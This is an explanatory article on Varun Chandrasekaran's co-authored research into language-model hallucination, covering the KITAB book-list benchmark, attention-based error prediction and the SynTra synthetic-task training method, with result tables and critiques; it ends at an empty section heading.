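# Varun Chandrasekaran's work on hallucination: the KITAB test and training on synthetic tasks

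## What counts as hallucination, and answers as sets of constraints

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not they have anything to base it on. Researchers call the output a hallucination when it is false, made up, or unsupported by a text the user supplied. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, co-wrote two studies of hallucination with researchers at Microsoft, both from October 2023. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could list an author's books that meet a stated condition. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) used a method called SynTra, which trained two smaller models on an artificial name-finding exercise to see whether they would then invent less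 when summarizing real documents.

Chandrasekaran is third of eight authors on KITAB and fourth of eight on SynTra, and he is the only author the two papers share. The findings are joint, and neither paper is a guide to his personal opinions. In a third paper, *Attention Satisfies* (2023), Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues developed the way of describing factual questions that KITAB later used. According to Chandrasekaran's publication list, all three papers appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in May 2024.

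Most of Chandrasekaran's work is on topics other than hallucination. The Coordinated Science Laboratory at Illinois lists his research area as security and privacy, and much of his earlier work is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. According to his October 2022 CV, he became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research and an adjunct assistant professor at Illinois that August, just after his doctorate at Wisconsin–Madison. He is now an assistant professor at Illinois. The papers reflect both posts, as KITAB lists him under Illinois and SynTra marks his share as work done at Microsoft Research.

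### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-2, the open model from Meta that Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied, has 32 layers in its smallest version and 80 in its largest. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the lists for later ones, and a component called an MLP changes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

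Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays" to illustrate how this might produce a fact. Earlier research suggests that the MLPs retrieve "basketball" at the tokens of the player's name and attention then moves it to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs it.

The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it does these calculations. Training sets them by having the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text. An answer "from memory" comes from the weights alone, without a stored list of facts. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and in its standard form it changes the weights.

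Developers can also change the model's input without changing its weights. A system message is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's own words, for instance that the model is a helpful assistant. The model converts this message to embeddings, so a researcher can add extra embeddings that correspond to no words and adjust them numerically, as SynTra does. Another method, retrieval-augmented generation, uses a search system to find relevant documents and put them in the prompt. The model can draw on this text (its "context") but may not stick to it.

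### Two failures with one name

A model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, with no documents supplied, might name Haruki Murakami, although the winner was Jon Fosse. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives this example of a false answer from memory. A model could also be given a meeting transcript and write a summary that mentions a "fixed liability response", a term that nobody used and that does not exist. Jones and colleagues use this case to show that such additions are hard to police, because a simple rule-based program would struggle to pick out the phrase as worth checking, let alone tell that it was fictional.

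Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) name both kinds in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A hallucination is extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, whether it contradicts the supplied text or adds to it.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" had an earlier meaning. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the source text and extrinsic if the source neither confirmed nor contradicted it. The "fixed liability response" is therefore extrinsic by the 2022 definition and intrinsic by the 2025 one. Usage has not settled. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (October 2025) keeps the 2022 definitions, while Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt the 2025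 ones in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*

Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from factual error. In one example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By December 2024 that is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the Games take place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is factually correct but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

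SynTra is easy to classify. Jones and colleagues define hallucinations as "grounding errors", output containing some information that the context does not support, and they assume that the context always holds everything the answer needs. KITAB is harder to classify. It mainly tests memory, but Abdin and colleagues check the answers against public book records because nobody outside OpenAI can check them against GPT-4's training data. A title that is wrong by the records could still match an error in the training text, in which case HalluLens would not count it as a hallucination. Abdin and colleagues call such titles "potentially hallucinated", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. KITAB also has a condition in which the model receives the author's full list of books, so mistakes there are about supplied text.

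The distinction affects which detection methods work. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) compared ways of detecting hallucinations in six open models. Methods that look for disagreement among several sampled answers worked on extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones, where the model's attention to the input was a better guide. Liu and colleagues ask what people would be measuring if they claimed to have cut hallucinations by 40%, and whether the gain would carry over to another setting. For KITAB and SynTra, it is safest to assume it would not, because training a model to stay within a transcript gives it no new knowledge of Toni Morrison's novels.

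### Questions as constraints

A request for a book by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980 has two constraints, one on the author and one on the date. *Sula* (1973) meets both. *Beloved* (1987) is also by Morrison but was published too late, and *Roots* (1976) falls within the dates but is by Alex Haley.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write a factual query as a set of pairs (C₁, V₁), …, (C_K, V_K). Each C_k is the string of tokens that states a constraint, such as "Toni Morrison". Each V_k is a check that returns 1 if the answer Y meets that constraint and 0 if it does not. The answer is correct if V_k(Y) = 1 for every k, and otherwise it is a factual error. A simple question, such as a player's year of birth, is a query with one constraint.

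Checking each constraint separately shows which part of the request the model missed, whereas a single right-or-wrong mark treats *Beloved* and *Roots* alike. According to the paper, the scheme handles constraints joined by "and", leaves "or" for future work, and does not cover every factual question. When the request is for *all* such books, *Sula* alone passes every check but is still a poor reply, so KITAB also has to score missing titles.

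Some constraints leave far fewer valid answers than others. Abdin and colleagues measure this by constrainedness:

κ = 1 − S/N

Here N is the number of candidate items and S is the number that satisfy the constraint. If an author wrote 20 books and 2 of the titles start with B, then κ = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If 18 of the 20 titles contain no city name, the constraint "no city name" has κ = 0.1. A constraint that no book meets has κ = 1. Adding a second constraint cannot increase S, so κ rises or stays the same.

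*Attention Satisfies* uses the same word for the number of solutions alone, so a query with fewer solutions is more constrained. The two definitions can give different results. A query with 2 valid books out of 20 and one with 2 out of 200 are equally constrained by the count, but κ is 0.9 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that Llama-2 did worse as the number of solutions fell, but their results also show that difficulty depends on the type of constraint as well as its constrainedness, κ. For every pair of letters, they asked for English words that start with one and end with the other. Every word has exactly one first letter and one last letter, so the two constraints are equally selective on average over the whole alphabet. Yet the smallest Llama-2 got the first letter right 93% of the time and the last letter 23% of the time.

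The other measure of difficulty is popularity, meaning how widely known the person or thing in the question is. The ideal measure would be how often a name occurs in the training text, but outsiders usually cannot count this. Both papers instead use the number of site links on the subject's page in Wikidata, the open database that connects Wikipedia's articles across languages. Abdin and colleagues prefer links to page views because views vary with the season. Among the basketball players in *Attention Satisfies*, Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant fall in the top band, with 90 to 140 links, and Kimmo Muurinen falls in the bottom one, with 10 or fewer. The measure is crude. For example, R. Kelly is near the top of the same table, but he is far better known as a singer, and that fame presumably did little to spread facts about his basketball career.

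The Llama-2 models gave the right birth year more often for players with more links, so link count tracks accuracy even if it is a crude measure. The larger models did better on obscure players. Across the whole set, the 70-billion-parameter version got 66% of the years right in 2023, while the 7-billion version got 18%.

### Attention to the constraint words

*Attention Satisfies* tries to explain such errors by examining attention inside the model. Each layer of a model runs many attention operations in parallel, called heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight for how much it contributes to the next word. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recorded the weights on each constraint's tokens, taking the largest when a constraint had several tokens. Greater attention to the constraint correlated with more accurate answers. They then fed the weights, 5,120 per constraint for the largest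 Llama-2, into a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the answer meets the constraint. They tested this method, called SAT Probe, on ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On two-constraint book questions with the 70-billion-parameter model, SAT Probe scored 0.84, and the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) scored 0.76. On basketball players' birth years, the probe scored 0.81 and confidence scored 0.91. Overall, the probe did roughly as well as confidence or slightly worse. But it can identify which constraint failed, and in the two smaller models it could usually flag a likely error halfway through the computation.

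The attention weights contain information beyond popularity, since SAT Probe beat a predictor that used popularity alone, 0.81 to 0.74 on the birth years. Attention does still predict popularity fairly well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on the basketball players.

The experiments don't establish whether weak attention causes the errors, because they measured attention without altering it. The paper leaves intervention to future work. Besmira Nushi, a co-author of both this paper and KITAB, went further in a Microsoft Research Forum talk, saying that very weak attention patterns appear "whenever factual errors occur". But the paper reports errors in which the model did attend to the constraint.

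Later research supports attention as a signal of correctness more than any one explanation of it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) found that attention over the prompt alone still predicts whether an answer is correct, though less well than attention over the answer. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) say in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the mechanisms behind such detectors are poorly understood. They trace the success of several to "attention sinks", tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention. Confidence is also an inconsistent standard of comparison. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of model uncertainty on four benchmarks and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

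KITAB also uses constraints but not the probe. OpenAI does not publish the attention weights of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so Abdin and colleagues judge the two models by their answers alone.

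## KITAB: asking for lists of books and scoring the answers

Judging a model by its answers alone requires a record of what each author wrote and a way to check every title against the request. Abdin and colleagues built that record from Wikidata and Open Library, a public online catalogue of books.

### Authors, books and questions

The team drew 20,000 writers at random from Wikidata. It dropped those born before 1850 and those with fewer than 10 or more than 300 works linked to their page, which left 1,505. Of these, 599 had at least five books in Open Library after cleaning. The team also included 12 well-known authors, picked by hand to test the cleaning, for a total of 611.

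The team kept only English titles, removed books with more than two authors and checked authorship against Wikidata. Catalogues list the same book many times, in different editions and under slightly different titles, so the team then merged titles that were at least 80% alike, or where one contained the other, and gave each merged book its earliest date. The variant titles still count in scoring. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* ends in "h", but its full title, *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid*, ends in "d", so the book is a valid answer to a request for titles ending in either letter.

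Every question names an author and adds one or two constraints on the books, drawn from eight types. Seven types restrict the title, which must start with a given letter, end with a given letter, have a given number of words, include or omit a person's name, or include or omit a city's name. The eighth sets a range of years for first publication. KITAB has 8,239 questions with one book constraint and 4,750 with two. On average, about a third of the author's books qualify under one constraint and about an eighth under two. About 8% of the one-constraint questions have no valid answer, because the team deliberately included cases such as a letter that begins none of the author's titles.

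### Three ways of asking

In the no-context condition, the prompt contains the author's name, birth year and the constraints, and the model answers from memory. The with-context prompt also lists all the author's books in KITAB, with their dates. This imitates a search system that has found everything relevant, so the model only has to filter the list. In the self-context condition, the model first lists the author's books itself, then selects from that list. All three prompts ask for a one- or two-sentence reason before each title, since models often do better when they write out their reasoning first.

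Abdin and colleagues also ran a simpler check. They gave the model one book at a time and asked whether the book met the constraint. Half of the 400 books did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

### Scoring an answer

The scoring program compares each title in an answer with the author's recorded books, using the same loose matching as the cleaning. Repeated titles count once. A title that matches nothing is irrelevant. The program cannot tell whether such a book is invented or by someone else, because that would take a list of every book ever written. Titles that do match are either satisfying or unsatisfying, depending on whether they meet the constraints. The three shares add up to one:

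p_irr + p_sat + p_unsat = 1

Completeness, p_comp, is the share of the correct books that appear in the answer. An answer is all correct only if p_sat = 1 and p_comp = 1. A title with one word too many or too few still passes a word-count constraint.

In one example from the paper, GPT-4 was given a list of 31 entries for Gabriel García Márquez and asked to find the titles ending in "a". The correct answers are *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, but GPT-4 returned *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*. Both are real books by García Márquez, so the irrelevant share is 0. Neither ends in "a", so the satisfying share is 0 and the unsatisfying share is 1. Completeness is also 0 because GPT-4 found neither correct book. If GPT-4 had returned *Love in the Time of Cholera* instead of *In Evil Hour*, the satisfying share, the unsatisfying share and completeness would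 all have been 0.5.

The three shares have a denominator of zero if a model lists no books, and so does completeness if no book is valid. The paper does not explain how the program scored these cases. They could matter for questions about city names, where an empty list is sometimes the right answer. GPT-4's answers from memory were all correct on 31% of those questions and on at most 11% of any other type.

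### Results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The table gives averages over the questions with one book constraint. In some rows, the three shares do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Model and condition | Irrelevant | Satisfying | Unsatisfying | Completeness | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no-context | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, self-context | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
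| GPT-4, with-context | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, no-context | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, self-context | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, with-context | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

When GPT-4 answered from memory, about a quarter of the titles in a typical answer were irrelevant, and the answer missed three quarters of the correct books. Supplying the list nearly eliminated irrelevant titles and almost tripled the share of correct books GPT-4 found, but fewer than a third of its answers were entirely correct.

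Abdin and colleagues capped answers from memory at 400 tokens, which may explain some of the missing titles. That leaves room for perhaps ten titles with reasons, while a prolific author may have dozens of books with no city in the title. On questions asking for such books, GPT-3.5's completeness rose from 0.11 to 0.26 in the self-context condition, where the cap was 3,000 tokens. GPT-4's rose only from 0.31 to 0.32, so the cap was probably a minor factor for that model.

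Having the models write their own list first backfired. In GPT-4's initial lists, 42% of the titles were irrelevant, and 33% were still irrelevant among those it then selected. The constraint sometimes seems to have influenced the initial list as well. Asked for books by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, a scholar of Latin American politics, with titles starting with "v", GPT-4 listed "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", followed by four titles about the Catholic Church and European dictatorships. Fitzgibbon wrote none of these, and the correct answer was *Visual Outline of Latin American History*.

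Adding a second book constraint made the task harder. When GPT-4 answered from memory, its satisfying share fell to 0.34, and 6% of its answers were all correct. With the list supplied, its satisfying share fell to 0.54, and 19% of its answers were all correct. GPT-3.5's satisfying share was 0.15 from memory, and 0% of its answers were all correct, to the nearest percent. With the list, those figures were 0.40 and 7%.

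GPT-4 gave the most irrelevant titles for the least-known authors, those with up to ten site links on Wikidata. The rate dropped above that threshold but did not improve significantly further for more famous authors. Abdin and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a model uses capacity to memorize an author only after the name has appeared a certain number of times in training. The share of titles that satisfied the constraints, completeness and the all-correct rate showed no clear rise with popularity.

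### Did the list help, and was GPT-4 always better?

Having the list as context modestly improved the models' ability to satisfy constraints, though Abdin and colleagues are right that filtering remained unreliable. Their abstract's statement that context "is not helpful for satisfying constraints" is therefore too strong. GPT-4's satisfying share rose from 0.51 to 0.78 with the list, but part of that rise comes from the disappearance of irrelevant titles. A fairer comparison counts only books the author really wrote. Of those, roughly 68% were valid from memory (0.51 out of 0.75) and 79% with the list. For GPT-3.5, the figures are about 55% and 68%.

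GPT-4's satisfying share also depends on the type of constraint. The next table shows this share by type, along with the model's accuracy on single titles and the average constrainedness (the share of the author's books that do not meet the constraint).

| Constraint | Constrainedness | Satisfying, no-context | Satisfying, with-context | Single-title accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
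| Ends with | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Word count | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Person's name | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| No person's name | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| City name | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| No city name | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Publication year | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The list helped most with publication years because it included the dates. Among real books by the author, the valid share rose from about 58% to 90% for publication years, but fell from about 78% to 63% for word counts and also fell for city names.

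A high score in this table does not always show that a model applied the constraint well. A model that copied out the whole list would score about 0.92 on "no city name", because 92% of books have no city in the title, and GPT-4 scored 0.93. Abdin and colleagues take the results to mean that constraints on names are easier to apply to lists than to single titles, but for "no city name", at least, the difference could come entirely from how many books qualify.

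The same arithmetic explains most of the gap in the worst result, "ends with". GPT-4 judged single titles correctly 80% of the time, but when it was given the list, only 31% of the titles it returned were valid. A checker that was 80% accurate would do about as well. Out of 100 books, 11 would be valid. The checker would accept about 9 of those and wrongly accept about 18 of the other 89, so only a third of the titles it accepted would be valid. Completeness is stronger evidence that lists made the task harder, because the checker would find 80% of the valid titles and GPT-4 found 46%.

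Abdin and colleagues suggest that "ends with" is hard because the model has to plan several tokens ahead to reach the right letter. This makes sense when the model answers from memory, but is less convincing when the titles are already in the prompt and it only has to pick among them. Another possible reason is that models process tokens rather than letters, so they have no direct access to a word's last letter. In the earlier study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, Llama-2 did much worse on last letters than on first letters, which is compatible with either explanation.

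For most constraint types, GPT-4 did worse when fewer books qualified, but for "ends with" and city names it did better. Abdin and colleagues have no full explanation for this difference.

GPT-4 had a higher share of satisfying titles and higher completeness than GPT-3.5 in all three conditions. The KITAB paper says GPT-4 improved in every score, but in the main results GPT-3.5 gave fewer irrelevant titles when answering from memory, 0.20 against 0.26. GPT-3.5's mistakes were more often real books by the author that failed the constraint. The paper also suggests that scale alone may not solve the problem, but its evidence for this is thin because it compares only two models, whose sizes OpenAI has not published.

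### Errors in the book lists

To see how often KITAB wrongly marked a title as irrelevant, the team took 200 questions for each model and searched the web for the titles marked irrelevant. In 5% of GPT-4's sample and 6% of GPT-3.5's, at least one was a real book by the author that Open Library lacked. Such a title is usually only part of an answer, so the effect on the irrelevant share is smaller than these percentages and can't explain a share of 0.26.

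This check did not cover mistakes in the lists, and the paper's examples contain several. The García Márquez list has both "100 Years of Solitude" and "One hundred years of solitude". The 80% rule failed to merge them, so a complete answer to a question about books from 1967 would apparently need both. The list also includes an issue of the literary magazine *Granta* and a "Harvard Diss Romance Set" dated 1942, when García Márquez was a schoolboy.

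Dates are a bigger worry, since publication year is the most common constraint, with 3,043 of the one-constraint questions. The list for Johnston McCulley, the creator of Zorro, dates *Captain Fly-By-Night* to 2012 and *Black Grandee* to 2019. McCulley died in 1958, so these must be reprint dates. A model that used the original publication dates would lose marks. When the list is supplied, the prompt contains the same wrong dates, and the model only has to follow them. Some of the improvement on publication years may therefore be due to errors in the records rather than better filtering. The paper does not estimate how many dates are wrong.

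KITAB also covers only books, in English, and the original study tested only two models. Abdin and colleagues released the data along with the program that collected it so that others could build a new test from different authors, in case later models train on the published one.

### Later models

*Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a broad evaluation by Microsoft Research, tested nine language models on KITAB. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave scores for Microsoft's small Phi-4 models and OpenAI's o3-mini. Both reports share authors with KITAB. The Phi-4 report uses the terms precision and recall, but its GPT-4o figures are identical to *Eureka*'s figures for satisfying share and completeness. The table covers questions with one book constraint.

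| Model | Satisfying, no-context | Completeness, no-context | Satisfying, with-context | Completeness, with-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
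| o3-mini | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

By 2024, models had become better at filtering a list but hardly any better at recalling one. When the nine models in *Eureka* answered from memory, at least 20% of each model's titles were irrelevant, and none got more than 4% of its answers completely right. GPT-4 got 8% in 2023, but the gap may reflect differences in how the two studies ran the test, so comparisons within *Eureka* are safer. When given the list, the GPT-4 preview got 27% of its answers completely right and Llama 3.1 405B got 40%.

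Balachandran and colleagues confirmed some of the older findings. "Ends with" remained difficult for every model, although it was one of the types that improved most between releases. Irrelevant titles again fell sharply as site links rose from zero to about 20, then levelled off. Self-context, in which the model writes a list first, had done harm in 2023, but it now reduced irrelevant titles for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Llama 3.1 models, so the harm was not a general feature of the method.

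Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus share the same 14-billion-parameter base, but the second has extra training to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. That training improved filtering. When the models answered from memory, it made the answers more precise but even less complete. Reasoning can help a model discard doubtful titles without giving it books it never learned.

These scores, from April 2025, appear to be the latest published for KITAB. There seem to be none for the leading models of late 2026, so the results may be a poor guide to how current systems perform.

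### Newer tests of lists and constraints

Chandrasekaran returned to constraints in *BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4o to plan, write and check new test questions, with human developers reviewing its work. The result was two tests of 2,000 questions each. In one, the model being tested must find a meeting time that suits everyone's calendar. In the other, it must write a long text that includes, excludes or orders certain content.

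They scored seven models both on the fraction of constraints met and on whether an answer met all of them. For most models, the second score was nearly 50% lower. When no meeting time was possible, most models recognized this in under 40% of cases, while OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 70%. GPT-4o's scores fell steadily as constrainedness rose, without the reversals seen in KITAB. The calendar test gives the model all the facts it needs, so it measures planning rather than false memories.

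More recent tests of long answers usually let the model search. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions for AI agents that browse the web, many of which call for a full list. For one question, the agent must list every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. An answer is "fully correct" only if it contains every valid item and nothing else, the same standard as KITAB's "all correct". A separate category covers answers that include every valid item plus some wrong ones, because agents sometimes pad a list with guesses to avoid missing anything. Other agents stopped searching too early. Even the most advanced agents tested had trouble being both complete and accurate.

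The University of Pennsylvania's *MoNaCo* (2026) is closer to KITAB in one respect, since its 1,315 questions can test both a model's memory and its use of supplied documents. Answering each question takes many steps and draws on dozens, sometimes hundreds, of documents, but the final answer can be short. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show which fact the model got wrong, whereas KITAB checks every title separately.

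## SynTra: training a model on a list of names

A program can score answers to KITAB's questions because it has a list of each author's books. No such list exists for a meeting summary, so someone has to compare each statement with the transcript, and training would require that comparison for many thousands of outputs. Jones and colleagues saw no good way to do this in 2023. Simple rules would not reliably catch inventions like the "fixed liability response". Human readers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes because long documents are hard to keep in mind. The team used GPT-4 to judge the finished models but considered it too expensive to run during training. Cheaper approximations might measure the wrong thing.

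SynTra, short for "synthetic transfer", avoids the problem by training on an artificial task whose answers a program can check.

### Choosing the task

Jones and colleagues required a task on which models hallucinate often, so that there is something to correct, and on which a program can detect the hallucinations efficiently.

The team first tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence, or to splice two sentences by alternating their words. Models did badly at both, but their mistakes did not look like hallucinations. For example, splicing "the cat slept" with "rain fell hard" should give "the rain cat fell slept hard". Models often wrote one sentence after the other instead, without making anything up. In effect, this added a third requirement, that the mistakes resemble the ones the training is meant to remove. The team then settled on the names task and tried no others, so a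 better task may well exist.

In the names task, the prompt lists 100 names and asks for the first five whose first name starts with a given letter, in the order they appear. If fewer than five match, the model should return all of them. A program builds each list by randomly pairing first and last names from the 50,000 most common of each in the United States, so knowledge of real people helps little and the model has to use the list.

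The paper illustrates the task with a list of three names: Elis Smith, Joe James and Ella Towns. If the letter is E, the correct answer is "Elis Smith, Ella Towns". A model that answers "Elis Smith, Elanor James, Ella Towns" has invented Elanor James. The name starts with E and has a surname from the list, but a simple text search shows that the full name is not there.

Jones and colleagues worked mainly with Orca and Vicuna 1.1, two 13-billion-weight chat models built on Meta's original Llama. Before training, each model gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of its answers contained only names from the list. The task therefore met the first requirement for these models. It might not meet it for a stronger model, since GPT-4 invented almost no titles when KITAB supplied the list of books. Anyone applying SynTra to a current system would probably need a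 harder task.

### Why only one answer is correct

The program gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer contains an invented name. This verdict is hard to use with gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates how a tiny change in each trainable number would raise or lower a score. A tiny change usually leaves the verdict the same, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the numbers. Jones and colleagues note that other methods could handle such a verdict by trying changes and observing the results. They instead designed the task to have only one correct answer, then trained the model to make that answer more probable.

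A looser task would have far too many correct answers. Five names can appear in 120 different orders, and if any five names from the list would do, there would be about nine billion possible answers. Fixing the selection, the order and the format leaves one. If y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of that answer, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

L_names = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

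The loss is close to zero when the model gives every correct token a probability close to 1. In the example, raising the probability of "Ella Towns" after "Elis Smith" leaves less probability for "Elanor James".

The model is trained to copy lists exactly, in the hope that it will then invent less. This does not exactly optimize the true hallucination rate, though Jones and colleagues say it does, because the loss also penalizes swapping two real names, which invents nothing. The model did invent less on 1,000 new lists, even among answers that were not exactly right. Training all the weights worked better on these lists than training the postfix.

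The format may also have made the untrained models look worse than they were. The correct answer separates names with commas, but the prompt printed in the paper has no instruction to use commas. Some answers may have failed the exact match only because they listed the right names in another layout.

### Training the weights or a postfix

The team compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all 13 billion weights, with a method that kept the weights fixed and trained only a "postfix" of ten vectors. The postfix was added to the end of the system message, just before the user's prompt. Each vector has 5,120 numbers, the same size as a token's embedding in these models, so the postfix has 51,200 numbers, or about one for every 250,000 weights.

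Each vector starts as a copy of the embedding for a space, according to the appendix on training settings, or at random, according to another appendix. Gradient descent then adjusts the 51,200 numbers using the training examples. The model processes the vectors as if they were tokens, so its attention can draw on them when it writes the answer.

The system message already included an instruction to be honest and to use only the supplied context. The untrained models received the same message, so any gain from the postfix is in addition to what that instruction achieves. The team chose the number of vectors and the learning rate by measuring Orca's hallucinations on a separate set of real search questions, so real documents had some influence on the set-up, though not on the training itself.

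Jones and colleagues call their method prefix-tuning, after Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), but that method adds trained vectors at every layer of the model. SynTra adds them only at the input, which is closer to the "prompt tuning" of Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant's *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Li and Liang found that training only the input vectors worked much worse than training vectors at every layer, but they tested a model far smaller than Orca. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning's disadvantage relative to full fine-tuning shrank as models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights, so the simpler method was a reasonable choice for models with 13 billion.

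The team expected the postfix to transfer better than new weights would. Its vectors extend the system message, so they might act as a general instruction to stick to the supplied text, rather than only changing how the model handles lists of names.

Earlier work gives this some support. Li and Liang trained models to summarize news articles and tested them on sports articles, where prefix-tuning did slightly better than full fine-tuning. They called the reason an open question. Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other question sets. Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on four of them, by 12.5 points on questions about textbooks, and lost by less than two points on the other two. They suggest that freezing a model's weights makes it less able to memorize accidental patterns in its training data.

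In both studies, however, the training and test tasks were of the same kind. Going from a list of names to a doctor's notes is a much bigger jump. It is also unclear whether a postfix works like an instruction. When Lester and colleagues looked up the words closest to their trained vectors, they found clusters of related words but little that made sense as a sequence. Jones and colleagues report no such analysis of their postfix.

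### Reference data and the line-break problem

Every correct answer in the names task is a single line of text, so a model could learn that line breaks are a sign of a wrong answer and avoid them everywhere. It might then write "The items are:" and stop, because the list should start on a new line. Jones and colleagues call such a pattern a spurious attribute because it correlates with hallucination in the training task but not in general.

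To counter this, they also trained the models on reference data, ordinary prompts on which the model should keep behaving as it did before. They used 50,000 prompts based on SQuAD. Half simply asked a question about a passage, and the other half also asked the model to explain its reasoning or think step by step, which made the outputs more varied. The full loss is:

L = α × L_names + (1 − α) × L_ref

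L_ref measures how much the trained model differs from the original on the reference data. It uses KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model gives a line break and a full stop a 50% chance each as the next token. If the trained model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence from the original is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms).

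The weight α sets the balance between the two aims, from counting only closeness to the original model (α = 0) to counting only the names task (α = 1). For the mixed training, the team tried only α = 0.5, using 50,000 names prompts along with the 50,000 reference prompts. For training on names alone, it used 100,000 names prompts.

The reference data need no answer key, because the target is whatever the original model would have written. But the original model may hallucinate on these prompts too, in which case the training preserves the hallucinations. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was not a problem in practice.

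They tested the concern about line breaks by counting how many outputs contained a line break. The table shows the share for clinical notes, where line breaks are natural because the prompt asks for four headed sections.

| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 83.1% |
| All weights, names only | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| All weights, names and reference data | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| Postfix, names only | 86.5% | 28.5% |
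| Postfix, names and reference data | 88.4% | 57.0% |

Full training on names alone nearly eliminated line breaks from Orca's notes, and adding reference data restored most of them. Orca's postfix hardly changed its use of line breaks, as the team's reasoning about transfer would predict. But a postfix can also pick up accidental patterns. Vicuna's postfix removed line breaks almost as thoroughly as full training did, and adding reference data restored only about half of them.

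Jones and colleagues chose line breaks because they are easy to count. They expect reference data to also help with less visible patterns, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Two errors in the formulas

The paper's formula for the hallucination rate is reversed. It sets h to 1 when the source supports the output and 0 when it doesn't, then defines the rate as the average of h. That average is the share of outputs without hallucinations, so reducing it would make the model worse. The formula should use 1 − h. The reported results use the ordinary meaning, in which a lower rate is better.

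The main text also gives α = 0 for training on names alone, but the correct value is α = 1, which an appendix gives. Under the paper's formula, α = 0 would ignore the names and only keep the model as it was.

### Checking long answers since 2023

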